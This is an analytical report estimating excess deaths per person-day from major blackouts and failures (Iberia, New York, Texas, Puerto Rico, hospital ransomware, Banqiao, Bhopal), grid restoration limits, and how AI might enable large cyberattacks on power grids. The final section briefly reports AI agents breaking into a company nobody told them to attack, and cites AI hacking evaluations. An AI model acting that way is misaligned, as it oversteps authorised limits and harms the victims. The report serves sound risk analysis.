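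An earlier study of the same blackout, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), gave a more cautious estimate of 147 excess deaths over the same three days. The interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The study used Spain's daily monitoring system, which receives death notifications from registries covering 94 per cent of the population. There were 20 fewer deaths than expected on the day of the blackout, then 84 more the next day and 83 more the day after.

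To see how unusual this was, García-García and colleagues calculated three-day totals for every day between mid-April and mid-May in six different years. The blackout's total ranked twelfth out of 162, so an excess that large occurs on about one in 14 spring days, usually without a blackout. The monitoring system also lost its connection for a few days, but the notifications arrived later and the delay did not affect the final count.

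The two studies have similar estimates for women, with 125 excess deaths in the earlier one and 139 in the later one, but their findings on age differ. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84. Konstantinoudis and Riou criticise the earlier study for reporting no test of its model's predictions and for leaving out the pandemic years. Their own model is better documented, but both studies rely largely on the same death records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the seven officially counted, but it is much less certain whether it killed 30 or 300.

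### New York and the Tokyo region

In August 2003, a blackout hit New York City at about 4:10 p.m., on a day when temperatures were above 32°C. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the rest of the city that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. The official death toll was six.

In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) modelled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much deaths rose on the days of the blackout, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent (interval 28 to 287 per cent) and deaths from disease by 25 per cent (interval 12 to 41 per cent). In a conference summary of the same work, they estimated about 90 excess deaths in total. They gave no interval for that number, but the interval for deaths from disease implies a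 plausible range of about 40 to 150.

The New York blackout does not seem to have merely brought deaths forward by a few days. That would have left fewer deaths than usual afterwards, but the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. Earlier research that Konstantinoudis and Riou cite found that deaths in the city rose by 2 to 6 per cent over the one to three days after smaller outages between 2002 and 2014.

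Evidence from Florida's nursing homes also suggests that some deaths come well after the power fails. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha and colleagues) compared homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with homes that kept it. Residents of the homes that lost power had 24 per cent higher odds of dying within seven days and 12 per cent higher odds of dying within 30 days. The number of extra deaths roughly doubled between day seven and day 30 even though the percentage fell, because about four times as many residents normally die in 30 days as in seven.

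Yamasaki and colleagues found that deaths rose by 11 per cent (interval 2 to 22 per cent) in the first three days after the 2019 typhoon near Tokyo. They compared the change in deaths in districts that lost power with the change in districts of the same prefecture that kept it. In the next three days the difference fell to 2 per cent, which could easily be chance.

Even the early increase is uncertain. The affected districts already had higher death rates before the storm, and Yamasaki and colleagues acknowledge that an existing upward trend may explain some of the difference. The typhoon also damaged homes and blocked roads in the places that lost power. But officials in Chiba, the worst-hit prefecture, investigated individual cases and attributed seven of its nine disaster-related deaths to the power cut. One of the dead had relied on an electric oxygen machine at home.

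The data are too uncertain to calculate a death rate per person-day. Yamasaki and colleagues counted 93,200 household outages, but reports at the time, based on the electricity company's figures, put the peak at about 930,000. Yamasaki's team also left out Tokyo itself because they had no data on ambulance journeys there.

### Texas, 2021

BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in Texas, compared with the state's count of 246 deaths. It predicted each week's deaths from data for 2015 to 2019, using a straight line for long-term change and a smooth curve for the seasons. It then subtracted the predicted deaths, and those that doctors had attributed to COVID-19, from the actual total for the week ending 20 February.

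The journalists published their code. They also ran the same calculation for the five neighbouring states, which had severe weather but shorter and less widespread blackouts, and only Texas had such a spike in deaths. Deaths from cardiovascular disease were among those that rose sharply.

Ariel Karlinsky, an economist and statistician who studies excess mortality, later estimated 814 excess deaths. HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022), a public radio report, describes his argument that the power loss caused most of them, because neighbouring states had bad weather without a similar rise in deaths. The comparison supports him but cannot fully separate the two causes, because cold is more dangerous in an unheated house and many of those deaths resulted from the storm and the blackout together. His estimate is also not fully independent of the BuzzFeed analysis,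 which he had reviewed.

A one-week estimate can also miss later deaths. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water with others that did not. The death rate was 0.13 percentage points higher in the affected homes (interval 0.03 to 0.23), and the difference appeared in weeks three to five.

Some deaths will never appear in any count. Manjula Shah, who was 85, developed hypothermia at home in Austin and died in hospital during the storm. Her husband Lalji died four months later, a few weeks before what would have been their 65th anniversary. One of their daughters told the radio reporters that she thought he had died, indirectly, because his wife was gone. The state's count of 246 deaths includes Manjula but not Lalji, who also died too late to appear in a one-week estimate.

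### Why estimates for Hurricane Maria differ so much

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed much of its electricity grid, which took most of a year to repair. By the end of December the official death toll was 64. Estimates of excess deaths range from about a thousand to more than 4,600, mainly because researchers used different periods, kinds of data and assumptions about emigration.

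The period covered matters most for the earliest estimates. BuzzFeed News calculated 961 excess deaths by 28 October, using the same method as for Texas. In *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard calculated 1,139 by comparing deaths in the last months of 2017 with records from earlier years. A later study by Raul Cruz-Cano and Erin Mead found a somewhat higher figure, according to Maryland Today.

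Emigration makes an even bigger difference to the estimate of excess deaths. Many people left for the US mainland after the storm, which should have reduced the number of deaths expected on the island. At the 2016 death rate, a population of 3.3 million would have about 14,500 deaths in six months. If a tenth of those people were away throughout, the expected number would fall by about 1,450, so a researcher who allowed for emigration would count about 1,450 more excess deaths from the same death certificates.

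Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, used one model to estimate excess deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, with and without accounting for people leaving the island. They got about 1,200 using census population figures that ignored the departures, and 2,975 (interval 2,658 to 3,290) after adjusting for them. They preferred the higher figure, which Puerto Rico's government adopted as the official toll. The narrow interval reflects how closely the model fits the death records, but uncertainty about who had left is at least as important. For example, if the emigrants were mostly young and healthy, expected deaths would have fallen by less than the population did.

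The highest estimate came from a Harvard-led survey that asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had died, so it didn't depend on death certificates. The researchers found an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per thousand people between the hurricane and the end of December, compared with 8.8 in the same months of 2016, according to PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico*. Applying the increase to the whole island gave 4,645 excess deaths. But the households had reported only 38 deaths after the storm, so a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate a lot. Its uncertainty interval ran from 793 to 8,498.

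| Estimate for Puerto Rico | Period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed News | To 28 October 2017 | 961 |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | Last months of 2017 | 1,139 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, ignoring emigration | September to February | About 1,200 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, allowing for emigration | September to February | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |
| Harvard-led household survey | 20 September to 31 December | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |

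The survey is consistent with all the other estimates in the table, since they fall inside its interval. About 3,000 deaths seems the most credible figure because it is based on complete death records and allows for emigration, but it leaves out people who left the island and died elsewhere. *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* (Bettam, 2022) describes research that found 514 additional deaths among Puerto Ricans on the mainland over the same six months.

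The causes of death suggest that lost services caused many of the deaths. In the survey, families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or prevented access to medical care. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports more deaths over six months from heart disease, diabetes, sepsis, chronic lung disease and Alzheimer's disease. These are mostly long-term illnesses that people can live with if treated.

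### Deaths per million person-days

In Spain, about 45 million people went without power for ten hours, a total of 18.75 million person-days. The 167 deaths amount to about 9 per million person-days, with an interval from 1.5 to 16.

Ten hours is a reasonable estimate of the average outage. Some areas had electricity again after four and a half hours, 55 per cent of the national supply was back after a little over ten, and 99 per cent was back by seven the next morning. If supply returned steadily between those times, the average was between ten and eleven hours. At Spain's rate, Portugal's ten million people would have suffered nearly 40 excess deaths. That is well inside the interval for Portugal, so the lack of a clear excess there is not evidence that the blackout was less deadly in Portugal.

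The University of Houston's Hobby School of Public Affairs surveyed adults in the counties served by Texas's main grid, where 91.5 per cent of Texans live. Its report, *The Winter Storm of 2021*, found that 69 per cent had lost power at some point, for 42 hours on average. If children were affected in the same proportion, that makes about 32 million person-days without power. BuzzFeed's estimate then gives 22 deaths per million person-days, with a range from 13 to 30, and Karlinsky's gives 25.

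New York's death rate is less certain because nobody has published the average length of the outage there. If the city's eight million people lost power for an average of 12 to 28 hours, 90 deaths would mean a rate of about 10 to 22 deaths per million people per day without power.

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in April 2018 that electricity customers in Puerto Rico had lost about 3.4 billion hours of supply because of the hurricane. A customer is an account, and the island had about 1.5 million accounts for 3.3 million people, or 2.2 people each. The loss was therefore about 7.5 billion person-hours, or 312 million person-days, and 2,975 deaths gives a rate of 9.5 per million person-days. As a rough check, households in the Harvard-led survey reported an average of 84 days without electricity by the end of December, which comes to 277 million person-days. This total better matches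 studies that stopped in December. Using it, 1,139 deaths would give a rate of 4, and 4,645 would give 17.

| Blackout | Official count of individual deaths | Excess deaths | Million person-days without power | Excess deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 | 19 | 9 (1.5 to 16) |
| New York, 2003 | 6 | About 90 | 4 to 9 | 10 to 22 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 | 32 | 22 (13 to 30) |
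| Puerto Rico, 2017 to 2018 | 64 | 2,975 | 312 | 10 (4 to 17) |

In the last column, the ranges for Spain and Texas reflect statistical uncertainty about deaths, the range for New York reflects only the unknown length of the outage, and the range for Puerto Rico covers the different estimates of the death toll.

Each rate also has its own bias. The Spanish rate covers only the first hours of a blackout in mild weather, before most medicines or hospital fuel could run out, and it may include people who would have died that week anyway. The New York rate includes any effect of the heat that the model failed to remove. The Texan rate includes deaths from icy roads and from the loss of running water, which affected about half the population, but leaves out deaths after the first week.

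Puerto Rico's rate combines more causes than any of the others. Maria also flattened houses, blocked roads, contaminated water and closed clinics, so some of the 2,975 would have died even if the grid had kept working. But generators and outside aid kept many people alive. The rate would be about 11 if it included the 514 deaths on the mainland.

Spain and Puerto Rico have almost the same rate, although Spain's outage lasted hours and Puerto Rico's lasted months. This is partly a coincidence, since either rate could be off by a factor of two. But Puerto Rico's record shows little sign that the daily risk kept climbing during the outage. BuzzFeed's 961 deaths occurred in the first five and a half weeks. If nine-tenths of the island lacked power during that time, the rate was already 8 or 9, close to the average for the whole outage. The rate may have stayed fairly level because outside supplies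 replaced what people used, which would be much harder in a continent-wide blackout.

All four rates are far below the 2,600 deaths per million person-days in the simulation of a blackout during a heat wave in Phoenix. None of the real blackouts combined a total loss of power with weather nearly that hot, so they cannot rule out the simulation's result. They do suggest that a typical large blackout in a country that can still get help kills between a few people and a few dozen per million person-days.

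### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware, malicious software that makes an organisation's data unusable until it pays, can disable a hospital's computers without a power cut. Staff may lose access to medical records, scans and laboratory results, and ambulances may have to take patients elsewhere.

*Hacked to Pieces?*, a 2023 paper by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, used Medicare claims to compare American hospitals before and after ransomware attacks with hospitals that were not attacked. Normally, about three in every hundred Medicare patients in hospital die there, but during an attack this rose to about four. From this increase, the paper estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

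The total for all patients is almost certainly higher than that range, which covers only Medicare patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. It leaves out most younger adults and children, and anyone harmed because an ambulance had to travel further. Attacks can also overload hospitals that weren't attacked. After a 2021 attack on a group of San Diego hospitals, alerts for suspected strokes at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by about three-quarters.

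Linking a particular death to a cyberattack is harder. In 2020, a woman in Germany died after ransomware at Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors concluded that they could not show the delay had killed her. In June 2024, criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals, disrupting all of them at once. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

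The known death toll of ransomware is tiny compared with Hurricane Maria's, partly because most attacks have hit one hospital group at a time and patients could go elsewhere. They could not do so within a region if every hospital there were attacked at once, and the American estimate contains no evidence about how many people would die in that case.

### Dams and chemical plants

Some installations can kill directly when they fail because they hold back something dangerous. In August 1975, a typhoon brought more than a year's worth of rain to parts of Henan province in China, and the Banqiao dam collapsed, along with dozens of others. The storm had cut communication lines, which made it harder to warn people downstream. Chinese officials later estimated that the flood itself killed about 26,000 people. A widely quoted estimate adds 145,000 deaths from the disease and hunger that followed,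 for a total of about 171,000. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that the total might have been as high as 230,000.

These figures are much less reliable than those for Texas or Spain. China kept details of the disaster secret for decades, and nobody has published an excess-death calculation that others can check. If the higher figures are even roughly right, Banqiao killed more people than some major wars, and most of the victims died in the aftermath of the flood, because millions of people had lost their homes, crops and clean water, and help was slow to reach them.

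The world's deadliest industrial accident happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984. About 40 tonnes of the toxic gas methyl isocyanate escaped while people in the crowded districts nearby were asleep, and roughly half a million people were exposed. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, the Indian government later used a figure of 5,295, and Amnesty International estimates more than 20,000, including people who died of their injuries over the following years.

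A death rate per million person-days of lost service is of little use for dam failures and chemical leaks, because what escapes does the killing, as the toxic gas did in Bhopal. The number of direct deaths depends on how much water or poison escapes, how many people live in its path and whether a warning reaches them in time. The failure of one large dam could directly kill more people than any recorded blackout has killed through loss of service.

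## How much does the speed of recovery change the toll?

People seem to have died at about the same rate per day without power in Spain's 2025 blackout as in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. But Spain had about four excess deaths for every million people who lost power, while Puerto Rico had about 900. Almost all of that difference comes from how long the outages lasted. The average person was without electricity for about ten hours in mainland Spain and about 95 days in Puerto Rico, more than 200 times as long.

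Spain recovered quickly because the blackout left almost all the grid's equipment intact, so engineers mainly had to restart it. Puerto Rico took longer because Hurricane Maria had knocked down power lines across the island, which had no cables to a neighbouring grid, and crews and materials had to come by sea or air. The island's bankrupt power company also waited more than five weeks before it asked mainland utilities for help.

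### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start their pumps, fans and controls, and they normally take it from the grid. After a total blackout, operators have to begin with the few stations capable of a black start, which means starting without outside power. Many of these stations are hydroelectric dams, which need only enough power to open their gates, or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines.

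A black-start station sends power along a line to a larger station so that it can start. Operators connect some customers at the same time, creating a small working grid called an island. A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Adding a suburb makes almost no difference to a national grid, but it can overload the generators on an island with two power stations and black everything out again. Demand is also unusually high when power returns, because fridges, heaters and air conditioners all start together. Operators therefore add customers in small blocks. Once two islands are stable, operators synchronise their alternating current and join them. Larger islands can take larger blocks, so restoration usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

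Spain could recover from its blackout faster because France and Morocco could send it power while its own hydroelectric stations restarted separate parts of the grid. If those neighbours had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely on its own stations.

Operators use the first electricity to start other power stations, supply safety systems at nuclear plants and keep each island stable, so it does not always go to the people who need it most. Hospitals and waterworks are high on restoration lists, but a hospital far from an energised line still has to wait. After a large American exercise in 2023, the organisers recommended that industry and government keep discussing how to fit government priorities into restoration plans during a long outage, according to the American Public Power Association. In the formula for a blackout's toll, these priorities mostly affect r, the death rate, and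 hardly change N, the number of people without power. For example, reconnecting a waterworks protects everyone who drinks its water, even though their homes still have no power.

Operators practise restarting the grid in simulations. *2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary* (Thomas, 2026) describes a two-day drill in May 2026 run by PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. Its members rehearsed a restart with the whole area dark. In a review of its autumn 2025 drills, PJM (2026) reported that many newer operators had learned to balance generation with demand, and that some companies had realised their restoration plans needed more detail. Drills help to find such gaps, but nobody can black out the whole region to measure how long a real restart would take.

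### How long outages last

Equipment that still works can usually be back in service within a day or so, while broken equipment takes much longer. American outage records support this. *Exceedance Probabilities and Recurrence Intervals for Extended Power Outages* (Ericson, Cox and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long customers waited for power after outages that hit at least 10,000 customers between 2015 and 2021. It made separate estimates for six hurricanes and for California's preventive shut-offs, in which utilities switch off lines in dangerous weather to avoid starting wildfires.

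| Share of customer outages lasting longer than | All major outages | Hurricanes | Preventive shut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 70% | 87% |
| 1 day | 36% | 52% | 66% |
| 3 days | 10% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 days | 3.5% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| 7 days | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Preventive shut-offs were more likely than hurricane outages to last over a day, but almost none lasted over five days. The comparison is imperfect because a utility chooses when to end a shut-off and may have to wait for the weather. Still, it suggests that very long outages mostly come from physical damage.

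Drawing straight lines between the points in the table and measuring the area underneath gives an estimated average wait of a little over one day for all major outages and about two days for hurricanes. The tenth of outages that lasted more than three days account for roughly 40 per cent of the total time customers spent without power.

These estimates cover the contiguous United States, so they leave out Puerto Rico. Ericson and colleagues warn that seven years of data are a poor guide to how often the longest outages occur. They estimate that an average customer would have an outage of more than a week once in 790 years, or once in 290 years in the South. A single disaster on the scale of Hurricane Maria would change those figures considerably.

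*Power After the Storm* (Licker, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that extreme weather caused all of the 100 worst outage days in the central United States between 2014 and 2024. After a line of violent thunderstorms in August 2020, parts of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had no power for about two weeks. After storms like these, crews spend most of their time replacing poles, wires and small transformers, which utilities keep in stock and many line workers know how to install.

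### The wait for a large transformer

Large transformers are much harder to replace. They raise the voltage of electricity leaving a power station so that it can travel long distances, then lower it at the other end. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order.

The average wait for a new transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By the second quarter of 2025, a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by Power Magazine put the average at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Step-up transformers took more than 160 weeks by the first quarter of 2026, according to ColoradoBiz. In May 2026, pv magazine cited analysts at the accountancy firm PwC who put the wait for high-capacity units at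 up to four years. Demand for step-up transformers had risen by 274 per cent since 2019, partly because every new power station needs them.

Spare transformers would speed recovery, but they are expensive. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) put the price of a high-voltage transformer at more than $10 million in some cases, too much for utilities to keep a stock purely for emergencies. Prices have risen by more than three-quarters since then. American utilities share some spares but publish little about how many they have or where. A shared stock is enough only if few members need it at once. Ten spares would be plenty if one region lost three transformers, but would replace only a third of the losses if ten regions lost three each.

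Operators can often restore power without waiting three years for a new transformer. They can send power by another route, move a transformer from somewhere less important or persuade a manufacturer to supply them ahead of other customers. If the grid still cannot meet demand, they can rotate the cuts. Suppose ten million people depend on a damaged grid that can supply only nine-tenths of what they need. The operators could leave one million people without power for a month, or cut everyone off for about two and a half hours a day. Over the month, either choice would add up to about 30 million person-days without power. But rotating the cuts would kill far fewer people, because batteries could recharge, food would stay cold and dialysis clinics could open every day.

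Rotation works only if operators still control the network and enough lines survive to reach everyone. Otherwise, people cut off by the broken equipment have to wait for repairs.

### From person-days to deaths

Suppose a blackout cuts power to 100 million people and causes 9 deaths per million person-days without power, close to the rate in both Spain and Puerto Rico. If restoration takes three days on average, that is 300 million person-days and about 2,700 deaths. If it takes thirty days on average, that is 3 billion person-days and about 27,000 deaths.

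At that rate, the average wait would have to reach 111 days for the toll to pass 100,000, the lower limit for a major war. With a thirty-day wait, the rate would have to reach about 33, which is less than four times the rate in the example and only slightly above 30, the top of the range for Texas in 2021.

Blackouts with the same average wait for power can also have very different death tolls. If 90 million of the 100 million people get power back after one day and the other ten million wait three weeks, the average is still three days and the total is still 300 million person-days, but the ten million account for 210 million of them. If the death rate tripled to 27 per million person-days after the first week, about 5,200 people would die, nearly twice the 2,700 who would die if everyone waited exactly three days. The time taken to reconnect the last customers therefore deserves more attention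 than it gets in news coverage, which tends to treat restoring power to 90 per cent of customers as a success.

The death rate would probably change over a thirty-day outage, but it could rise or fall. Stocks of medicine and generator fuel would run down, and the depots that fill the fuel tankers also need electricity. But people would adapt by finding a neighbour with a generator, moving in with relatives who have power or getting help from a relief agency. Some of the frailest people would also die early, leaving a population better able to survive the rest of the outage.

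The table shows how much this matters if all 100 million people wait exactly thirty days. The changes in the rate are invented.

| Deaths per million person-days | Total deaths |
|---|---|
| 9 throughout | 27,000 |
| 9 in the first week, then 4.5 | About 17,000 |
| 9 in the first week, doubling every week after that | About 123,000 |

Puerto Rico's experience is closest to the first row, but outside help would be much scarcer in a blackout thirty times as large, so the rate would probably rise. No recorded blackout supports the weekly doubling in the third row, which is best read as a warning about how quickly the total can grow.

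### When every region needs help

American utilities rely heavily on mutual aid. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe how line crews regularly come from unaffected utilities after a disaster. Mutual aid therefore works only if the disaster spares some utilities.

Repairs take longer when neighbouring regions need their own crews. Suppose that a storm cuts off power to a region of ten million people, which has 100 repair crews and receives 300 more from its neighbours. With all 400 crews at work, people wait five days on average. That amounts to 50 million person-days without power, and at 9 deaths per million person-days, about 450 people die. If the same damage hits ten such regions at once and each keeps its own crews, repairs take four times as long and the average wait is 20 days. The 100 million people affected spend 2 billion person-days without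 power, and about 18,000 die. Forty times as many people die when ten times as many lose power, at the same death rate per person-day. The difference would be larger if fuel and medicine also ran short.

Electricity from other regions is another form of aid. During the winter storm of February 2021, utilities in the Midwest imported power from regions further east with milder weather. Texas could import very little because its grid has few connections to the rest of the country. Licker and colleagues give this as a reason to build more long-distance lines. Such lines would help much less if the regions at both ends had lost power.

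A blackout across many regions could still be short if it left equipment intact. Each region would then need few outside crews, although it would have to restart without power from its neighbours. A national blackout caused by faulty software might end within days, while a smaller one that destroyed transformers could last for months.

### What GridEx tested

NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, organises the largest rehearsal for an attack on it, GridEx, every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, from 18 to 20 November 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). That was 48 per cent more than in 2023.

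The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. Utilities spent two days working through their emergency plans, and a discussion exercise followed on the third. NERC published the lessons in March 2026. One concerned drones near power stations and substations, which utilities can watch for but are reluctant to stop in flight because US law treats a drone like any other aircraft, Utility Dive reported. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to clarify what technology utilities may legally use. Exercises are a good way to find such problems of legal authority.

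GridEx is a poor way to measure how long recovery would take. Nobody loses power during the exercise, so it cannot show how many patients would die or whether repair crews would come to work while their own families had no power. It is also far too short for real stocks to run out. Some utilities are also tested less thoroughly than others. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes a cut-down version that lets small utilities choose the simulated problems most relevant to them and skip the rest. Utilities can use it to meet some of their mandatory testing requirements. This is a sensible way to get small companies started, but taking part in GridEx does not prove that a utility could restart its part of the grid.

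Earlier exercises did consider slow recoveries. In the 2023 scenario, attackers struck again after repairs had begun and damaged spare equipment that crews needed, according to ASIS International (2024). The players then jumped forward a week and discussed shortages of diesel and other supplies. The 2021 exercise included telephone companies because crews need to talk to one another to coordinate a restart. Utility Dive reported that officials wanted to know the minimum that each location would need for power to be restored. Phone networks also need electricity, so a failure of both could take much longer to fix than a failure of either alone.

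The US Department of Energy runs a more realistic but smaller exercise, Liberty Eclipse, on Plum Island, New York. Utility staff defend systems like their own against real cyberattacks in a controlled setting. The exercise grew out of a military research project on restoring the grid after a cyberattack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid*.

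### Do hurricanes show that societies can cope?

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher who works in reinsurance, thinks a long blackout is very unlikely to end in riots, though many people expect it to. *Lights Out: What Hurricanes Reveal about Cyberattacks and Blackouts* (Johansmeyer, 2025) argues that natural disasters have already caused longer and wider blackouts than any cyberattack, and that people almost always respond by helping one another.

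Johansmeyer's main examples are the 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Hurricane Ida, which left more than a million households in Louisiana without power in 2021, many of them for over a week. Ida struck in extreme heat during the pandemic, a year after another major hurricane. Neither event led to civil unrest. A 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid affected 230,000 people for one to six hours. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to what he calls reversibility, meaning that engineers can usually undo the damage from a cyberattack faster than they can rebuild what a storm has destroyed.

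He acknowledges an important exception, the 1977 New York blackout. It lasted 25 hours, and looting and arson may have caused up to 80 per cent of the economic damage. But he counts only 22 cases of unrest after disasters worldwide since 1970. Other researchers have counted 176 and 225, so the number depends heavily on the definition. Even the higher counts are small compared with the number of disasters in that period.

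The argument is persuasive about public order but much less informative about deaths. Ida killed more than 80 people although there were no riots. Maria, which is not among Johansmeyer's cases, killed about 3,000 without a general breakdown of order. Calm still helps because it lets crews work, tankers move and neighbours share generators, but people also need insulin and clean water.

The comparison is also doubtful for an enemy who keeps attacking. Johansmeyer points out that after a hurricane passes, unaffected regions send aid and recovery begins quickly, but an attacker can wait for repairs to start and strike again. In April 2022, a failed cyberattack on Ukraine's grid included software designed to slow restoration, and about two million people might have lost power if the attack had worked. Johansmeyer discusses this attack but still considers an outage of a week or more unlikely,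 partly because Ida did so much more physical damage. That conclusion is reasonable for a single cyberattack, but it does not establish how long a series of attacks could delay recovery.

The effect of repeated attacks depends on a race between repair and damage. Suppose that P million people lose power at the start, crews reconnect c million a day and the attacker cuts off another a million a day. The number without power then falls by c − a million a day. If r is constant, the toll is

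D = rP² / 2(c − a)

If 100 million people lose power, crews reconnect ten million a day and the outage causes 9 deaths per million person-days, then without further attacks power is fully back in ten days and about 4,500 people die. If the attacker cuts off five million people a day, restoration takes 20 days and the toll doubles to 9,000. At eight million a day it takes 50 days and 22,500 people die, and at nine million it takes 100 days and 45,000 die. At ten million a day, restoration never finishes. Small changes in the attacker's strength therefore matter most when the attacker cuts people off almost as fast as crews reconnect them.

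Several things make it hard for an attacker to keep up such a pace. Each attack gives defenders a chance to find and fix the weakness it used, and Johansmeyer cites research suggesting that cyber weapons quickly lose their value. Operators can also disconnect computers and run some equipment by hand, if they have staff who know how. Repair can continue even in a war, as Ukrainian crews have shown by restoring power between bombardments. But an attacker who destroys spare transformers, as in the 2023 exercise, reduces c as well as raising a, and replacing the spares may take years.

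## How could AI cause or prolong such a failure, and how large could it be?

AI could cause or prolong a large infrastructure failure through misuse, malfunction or unauthorised action. Unauthorised action is mainly a danger with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

Most failures of these kinds would be small and short. At 9 deaths per million person-days without power, the rate in both Spain and Puerto Rico, a week-long blackout would have to affect 16 million people to kill about a thousand. A failure that large would have to hit many places at once and do damage that takes days to repair.

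### People using AI to attack

Cyberattacks on infrastructure require skilled people, who are scarce. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues that this scarcity has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks and that AI is removing that limit. With capable AI, a small group could attack many targets at once, which would make a failure more widespread. The failure could also last longer if the group attacked again during repairs or destroyed large transformers.

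It is harder to show that AI has already made attacks worse. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses quadrupled in size between 2017 and 2024, but for much of that period AI models could offer little help with hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers use AI, but left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

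The same report concluded that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A month earlier, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), citing the AI company Anthropic, had described autonomous agents conducting multi-stage attacks. The two probably differ on how much human help an attack can involve and still count as autonomous. In July, a large group of AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack, which supports the paper's account.

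The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos succeeded at 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a hacker has to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The article opens with a scenario in which an attack in 2030 cuts off power, phones and banks across the United States, and calls it "unnervingly plausible".

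The test result only weakly supports that scenario, because a real attack involves many steps. If an attack took ten steps, each with a 73 per cent chance of success and no second tries, all ten would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. An attacker who can try again has much better odds, although each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

### What a $100 billion attack would take

The United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), the AI policy research organisation GovAI estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on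 a grid has caused.

The result is similar when measured in person-days without power. GovAI's scenario, in which a hundred million people lose power for a week, comes to 700 million person-days. That is at least 12,000 times as large as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which caused at most 57,500 person-days, and about 30 times as large as the Iberian blackout of 2025.

GovAI considers two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. In both cases, the main limit is their ability to run the operation, because they would have to coordinate many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI finds no single narrow technical obstacle that AI might suddenly remove.

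A simple formula helps to explain why this is so difficult. If an attack has to succeed at n targets, and each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, the chance P that the whole attack works is

P = pⁿ

If an operation has 50 targets and a 90 per cent chance of success at each, the chance of succeeding at all of them is about 0.5 per cent. If AI raised the chance at each target to 99 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 60 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate how modest gains in reliability could make a large operation much more feasible.

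Spare targets would help the attackers even more. If they could try 70 targets and needed to succeed at any 50, they would almost always manage it with a 90 per cent chance at each. AI could therefore weaken the limit that GovAI identifies just by making extra attempts easier. The operation would also be easier if all the targets shared a weakness, since a method that worked at one would probably work at the rest.

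### Who would do it, and who is deterred

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor reason to adopt costly safeguards aimed at that scenario alone. An AI system that enabled low-skilled attackers to black out 100 million people would probably also pose more serious risks in other areas, so its developer would need strong safeguards regardless of the risk to the grid.

The most capable states may already be able to launch such an attack, so AI would add less to their capabilities. GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation makes these states very reluctant to launch one outside an active conflict, so it is unsure what effect lowering the barriers for them would have.

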